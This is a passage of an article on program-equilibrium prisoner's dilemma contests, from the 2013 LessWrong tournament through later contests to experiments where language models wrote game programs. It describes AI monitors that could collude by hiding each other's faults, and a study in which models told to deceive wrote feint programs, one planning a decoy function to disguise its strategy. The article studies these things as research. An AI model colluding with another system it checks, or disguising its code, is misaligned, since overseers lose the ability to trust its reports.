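| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a simulated EBot | 9 |
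| CooperateBot | Always | 8 |
| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot | 5 |

FairBot comes first partly because some of its proof searches fail. DBot and EBot both cooperate with FairBot because it defects against DefectBot. To prove that they will cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. It can't, so it defects against both and earns 3 points from each. If it could find these proofs, it would cooperate with both, score 13 and finish behind OBot. The winner therefore depends on the same open question that determines whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

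These rules also allow a partial estimate of what a FairBot with an oracle would have scored as a 22nd entry in 2013. It would start from a baseline of 1 point for each of its 21 games. It would have gained another 3 points through mutual cooperation with the CooperateBots, 3.4 to 4 by defecting against the four random programs, and 4 by exploiting skepsci's and Bayer's programs. It would have gained nothing above the baseline against Quinn, selbram or caa. The total is about 32, before adding the effect of cooperation by the nine other opponents.

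Quinn's program would have averaged about 38 points in that field. Each case of mutual cooperation adds 1 point, so unless FairBot exploited some of the nine, it would have needed mutual cooperation with at least seven of them to come first. That is possible, but it would have depended on entries such as nshepperd's, which crashed, and BloodyShrimp's, which was designed to trick its opponents.

The 2026 researchers also let the eight programs compete over many generations, with the more successful ones becoming more common. Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection was worse for both programs than in Mennen's tournament. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Only FairBot survived in some, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBots and JusticeBots. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, about 96% of populations reached full cooperation. The library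 contained no random programs, so these results do not test Mowshowitz's forecast that such programs would quickly die out.

In another set of experiments, each program received a probability for each possible opponent instead of the opponent's code. A program cooperated if the opponents it would normally cooperate with had a high enough total probability. The researchers measured the available information on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete knowledge of who the opponent was). When programs required a probability of at least 80% and the information came from the opponents' behavior, only mutual defection was stable at an information level of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with complete information.

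The researchers are interested in these thresholds because some AI safety methods use one AI system to check another, and the two could cooperate by hiding each other's faults. The LessWrong entrants were trying to make cooperation easier, but a designer of such a method would want to prevent it by keeping the systems' knowledge of each other below the threshold.

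## Later contests between programs that could read or run one another

selbram's repeat runs showed that chance had decided the top places in 2013. They didn't show whether better rules would have brought out better programs. Readers of the results proposed many changes, and organisers of later contests tried several of them.

### Rule changes proposed in 2013

In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, solipsist asked for enough trials to average out luck and a ban on timers, threads and nearly all libraries. Timers and threads make a program hard to analyse, but without them an entrant has no defence against an opponent that never finishes. solipsist therefore thought the payoffs might also have to change, perhaps to −1 for both players, so that nobody could gain by making an opponent run forever.

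Others wanted the organiser to enter a few standard programs, such as a CooperateBot, a DefectBot and a random program, so that everybody would know part of the field in advance. Some also wanted to keep the 21 old programs in the pool.

Members still disagreed about the language, this time between restricted forms of Python and Scheme. One asked about a language that allowed only primitive recursion, in which every program finishes. Another objected that entrants could not then simulate their opponents, because no such language can express an interpreter for all of its own programs.

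The commenter who had raised Rice's theorem wanted to make reading code unnecessary. Each program would receive its opponent and a copy of itself as sealed objects that it could run but not inspect. The commenter doubted that this would leave entrants much to do, because two programs that start by running each other never finish. But solipsist's copying program, which sometimes cooperates without running anything, needs only these sealed objects.

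The same commenter, who had proposed machine-checked statements about each program, then suggested dropping the programs. Entrants would submit only axioms about whom they cooperated with, and the logic language Prolog would combine two players' axioms and deduce their moves. Another member asked what would happen if the two sets contradicted each other, since a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The commenter replied that Prolog searches in a fixed order, so the first answer it found within the time limit would count. An entrant who knew that order could presumably have written axioms to exploit it.

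Mennen was disappointed with the results and undecided about a second contest. Mennen would run one only after finding rules that made it easier to write effective programs. Mennen thought the suggestions ranged from probably unhelpful to difficult to implement.

### Running opponents without reading them

In August 2014 another LessWrong member, tetronian2, announced a tournament that closely resembled the sealed-code proposal. A program could run its opponent from any point in a match, with any history of earlier moves, but could not see the opponent's code. Each match lasted 100 turns, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Entrants wrote in Haskell, and tetronian2 offered to translate written descriptions for people who didn't know the language.

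Chance mattered much less than in 2013. In each round, all the remaining programs played each other and the lower-scoring half dropped out, until one program remained or the survivors tied. tetronian2 ran this whole procedure 1,000 times.

Only eleven programs took part, one of them an early version that its author had asked to replace. BloodyShrimp and Sniffnoy missed the announcement. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the victory, each finishing first or joint first in 968 of the 1,000 tournaments. TatForTit won the other 32, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot finished first or joint first in 963.

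The top three programs used simulation to find out whether an opponent would punish a defection, and they cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. Cooperation is hard to sustain this way in a match of known length. No opponent can punish a defection on the last turn, so both players have a reason to defect then. If both are going to defect on the last turn anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter defection on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first.

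One entrant described a simple program that stops this. It defects if either player has ever defected. On turn 98, it simulates the opponent on turns 99 and 100, and defects immediately if the opponent would defect on either. Otherwise it cooperates. An opponent that defects on turn 98 or earlier gains 2 points on that turn but loses 2 on each of the two or more turns that remain. An opponent that would defect on turn 99 or 100 faces defection on the last three turns.

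Two copies of this program cooperate for all 100 turns. Their simulations end because the simulated copy is at turn 99 or 100, when it runs no simulations. The turn number serves the same purpose as the rank in So8res's MimicBots, and the program does not need a quine.

Simulation may have added little to the winners' scores. DavidMonRoBot's author pointed out that the program played plain tit for tat against any opponent that ran simulations, and that only three opponents didn't run them. The author thought tit for tat alone would have done about as well.

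Programming effort didn't help much. Pip, a program of almost 500 dense lines, used simulations to sort its opponents into many types. It never survived the first stage in 1,000 tournaments, and it defected against a copy of itself. AnderBot, which defected at random 10% of the time after its opening turns, never survived the first stage either.

A commenter objected that running a program reveals much less than reading it, and that the rules made clique programs impossible. tetronian2 agreed that the contest was not really about program equilibrium. There were still technical problems, even though programs couldn't read each other's code. Before the deadline, an entrant's test program beat one of the sample programs by 500 to 0 because tetronian2's time-limit function malfunctioned when one simulation ran inside another.

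### The Darwin Game

In 2020, the LessWrong member lsusr ran *The Darwin Game*, a contest with full access to source code. It was based on a game that Mowshowitz had described three years earlier. On each turn, both players choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers add up to 5 or less, each player scores their own number, and otherwise neither scores. A match lasts at least 100 turns.

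lsusr called this a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, but defection is no longer always the best reply. Against an opponent that insists on 3, playing 3 earns nothing and playing 2 earns 2 points. Two cooperative programs alternate between 2 and 3, for an average of 2.5 each.

The contest ran over many generations, as one commenter had wanted in 2013. Each program started with 100 copies, and its share of all the points in one round became its share of the population in the next. Two copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 points each per turn, so an early lead tended to grow. Fifty-four programs competed, including some deliberately silly ones that lsusr supplied.

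Unlike Mennen, lsusr allowed entrants to share code, and ten people pledged to join a clique led by Vanilla_cabs. Each would submit a program called CloneBot, with space at the end for the member's own code. The clones would cooperate with each other until round 90, when the outsiders should have been gone, and then each would run its member's code. Eight members kept the agreement, one submitted nothing, and the tenth, Multicore, submitted a program that only posed as a CloneBot.

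To recognise an ally, a CloneBot compared the opponent's text with its own up to the point where the members' own code began. It first split the text into lines with Python's standard `splitlines()` function, which treats an obscure character called the group separator as a line break. The Python interpreter doesn't treat it as one, so Multicore put group separators in place of the line breaks after a comment sign. The CloneBots' test found the correct lines of code, but Python read them as one long comment and skipped them. Multicore's own code then ran from the first round. Multicore spent more than eight hours finding the trick, including some time reading Python's own source code.

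Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot won. According to the final instalment of *The Darwin Game*, it took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually displaced every other program. The clique didn't survive to round 90, so its members' own code never ran. *The Darwin Game* also reports an unofficial run that left out one program by mistake, in which all eight clones died between rounds 42 and 60.

Under the 2013 scoring formula, a clique of five could have won, but this one lost with eight members. According to Multicore, the clones attacked outsiders more and more as the rounds went on, so the two sides lowered each other's scores. EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with both. Mennen's tournament was a single round-robin, so it had no later rounds in which aggression toward outsiders could have hurt the clique.

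The contest also produced a working version of the 2013 "PoltergeistBot". Zack_M_Davis had published the code of AbstractSpyTreeBot, which simulated its opponents. Another entrant, Measure, wrote MeasureBot, which checked whether it was running inside another entrant's program. lsusr explains in *The Darwin Game* that MeasureBot then replaced the simulating program's `move` function with one that always returned 0, so MeasureBot could safely play 5 on every turn.

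Multicore had expected attacks like this, so EarlyBirdMimicBot simulated only programs with at most two opening brackets in their code. A program needs two to define its basic functions, which leaves none for calling anything dangerous. The rule was so strict that the bot simulated only two programs, both helpers that Multicore had persuaded other people to submit.

Apart from defeating the clique's test, the winner got almost nothing from access to source code. The runner-up, CooperateBot by a member named Insub, used only the previous turn. It mostly copied the opponent's last number if the two numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise chose at random between two replies. Mowshowitz came third without writing any code, because lsusr programmed entries from written descriptions.

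### Short programs on Manifold

Isaac King returned to Mennen's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, where people bet on the winner. The contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, gave each JavaScript program its opponent's source code and its own, so nobody needed to write a quine. Programs also received the history of the match and a function for running code. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and King converted each result to an average per game. He also added a CooperateBot, a DefectBot and a tit-for-tat program.

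Many entries didn't work, even at 240 characters. King received 62 and disqualified eight before the start, mostly for changing variables that the tournament itself or other programs might use. He removed another twelve during play, eight of them for syntax errors, and restarted the tournament each time. Mennen's rules would have given those twelve programs low scores instead.

The remaining 42 programs would each have scored 84 if all had cooperated. Multicore won again, with 85.5. The winning program simulated the opponent's next move, and then the opponent's moves on the following two turns if it defected twice. If the predicted moves were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated only with programs that would punish it for defecting, and exploited CooperateBots and most random programs.

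Some opponents tried to detect simulations by checking the name of the function that had called them. Multicore avoided detection by fitting a replacement for King's function into the 240 characters. This replacement worked, unlike the one nshepperd wrote for `eval` in 2013.

The scoring formula also works for these matches, so simple programs in the two contests can be compared. The last two columns below show how often opponents cooperated with each kind of program. The 2013 figures come from the repeat runs, with selbram's program used in place of a DefectBot.

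| Program | Manifold score | Place out of 42 | Opponents' cooperation, Manifold | Opponents' cooperation, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 57.0 | 26 | 18% | 40% |
| Cooperates half the time | 45.8 | 39 | 29% | 55% |
| Always cooperates | 42.3 | 42 | 50% | 65% |

The coin-flipping program, which would have been a contender in 2013, finished near the bottom. Mowshowitz had predicted this for a rerun of Mennen's tournament. The Manifold result only partly supports his prediction, because most matches were long enough for a program to detect random play from earlier moves. Tit for tat, which reads no code, came tenth with 66.2 points.

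Entrants also knew far more about their opponents than in 2013, since each person could submit up to three programs and had to publish all but one. Benjamin Cosman came second with a program that had prepared responses to particular opponents.

Betting on the contest led an entrant called roma to submit three programs that helped Multicore's, though the two had no arrangement. Roma had worked out that it was easier to profit by helping a strong program and betting on it than by writing a winner. A fourth program happened to cooperate with Multicore's as well. Four such helpers could add as many as 8 points to a program's score, enough to lift the winner above 84. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without any helpers.

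Manifold also hosted King's sequel, which had stricter rules. Entrants would submit a new program in each of three rounds, and all earlier programs would be published and keep competing. King asked players not to collude and ran every program in isolation, so an attack like MeasureBot's could not work.

Isolating the programs slowed the matches. When Multicore tested the new system, about 200 of 1,200 pairings took an hour, and even simple simulations often ran out of time. King had also decided to give a program 3 points whenever its opponent failed to answer, so an entrant could gain 2 points by stalling an opponent that would otherwise have defected. Mennen's payoffs for "Other" had prevented this.

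### Programs written by language models

In all these contests, people wrote or described the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave this work to large language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first tested whether the models could read strategies, using 239 programs from a Python library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave a model one program's code and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate for ten turns in a row with an opponent that always cooperated.

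This is the same test that JusticeBot performed, except that the models read the code instead of running it. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some weaker models got fewer than half right when they had to answer at once, but about 80% when they could reason first. Programs that used random numbers were harder to classify, as they had been for the 2013 entries that simulated their opponents.

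In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each match had ten turns, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each program received its opponent's current code while running. After each match, both models saw the other's code and wrote new programs. A series had ten matches, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. The models had one of three instructions: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped.

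The deceptive models tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often used feints, according to a second language model that classified the programs. But they didn't score substantially more than their opponents, and the cooperative models lost only moderately to them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which of the three types would spread in a population where higher scores meant more copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over.

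One deceptive model playing the coin game planned to disguise its program much as solipsist had planned to. The program would predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, but a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` would make it look simpler. The finished code made the predictions but did not include the decoy.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the models settled on versions of tit for tat and dropped the parts that analysed code. The models could still adapt, because they saw the opponent's last program before writing their own next one. Only about 10% of the programs written after the first match showed no reaction to that program.

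A smaller experiment tested programs closer to the clique programs of 2013. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 turns, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. This is weak evidence that they recognised each other, because the instructions also recommended cooperating at the start and playing tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two plain tit-for-tat programs would have cooperated on every turn.

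Clark (2026), in *Import AI 440*, describes related work at the Japanese company Sakana, where language models wrote programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs fight each other. Each new program had to beat a growing collection of earlier ones, and the models had no reason to cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models play games that include a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but they choose each move themselves and exchange no programs.

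### Whether the obstacles of 2013 remain

The effort of programming discouraged Illano from entering a more complex program in 2013, but it is no longer much of an obstacle. Kimi K2 typically took a few seconds to a minute to write a strategy, and all of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments together cost less than 50 dollars.

Reading an opponent's code is still a problem in a one-shot game, because the model that can read it doesn't run during the game. The submitted program has only the tools its author gave it. This mattered little in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, since the programs could learn from earlier turns and the models could rewrite them between matches. Programs in Mennen's tournament had no earlier turns to learn from, and entrants couldn't rewrite them between matches.

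An organiser could remove this problem by letting programs consult a language model during the game. Suppose an opponent cooperates if the model predicts that the program it faces will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If the model is right with probability a whatever that program does, the opponent cooperates with probability a against a cooperator and 1 − a against a defector. Under Mennen's payoffs, cooperating gives the higher expected score if the difference, 2a − 1, is greater than 1/2, so the model has to be right more than three quarters of the time.

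The best models of 2025 were well above that level on library programs. Predicting a tournament entry would be harder, because its move might depend on the program trying to predict it, and its author might try to mislead the reader. Replacing names with meaningless strings removes clues, but the name `eq?`, which solipsist redefined, would have given a false one.
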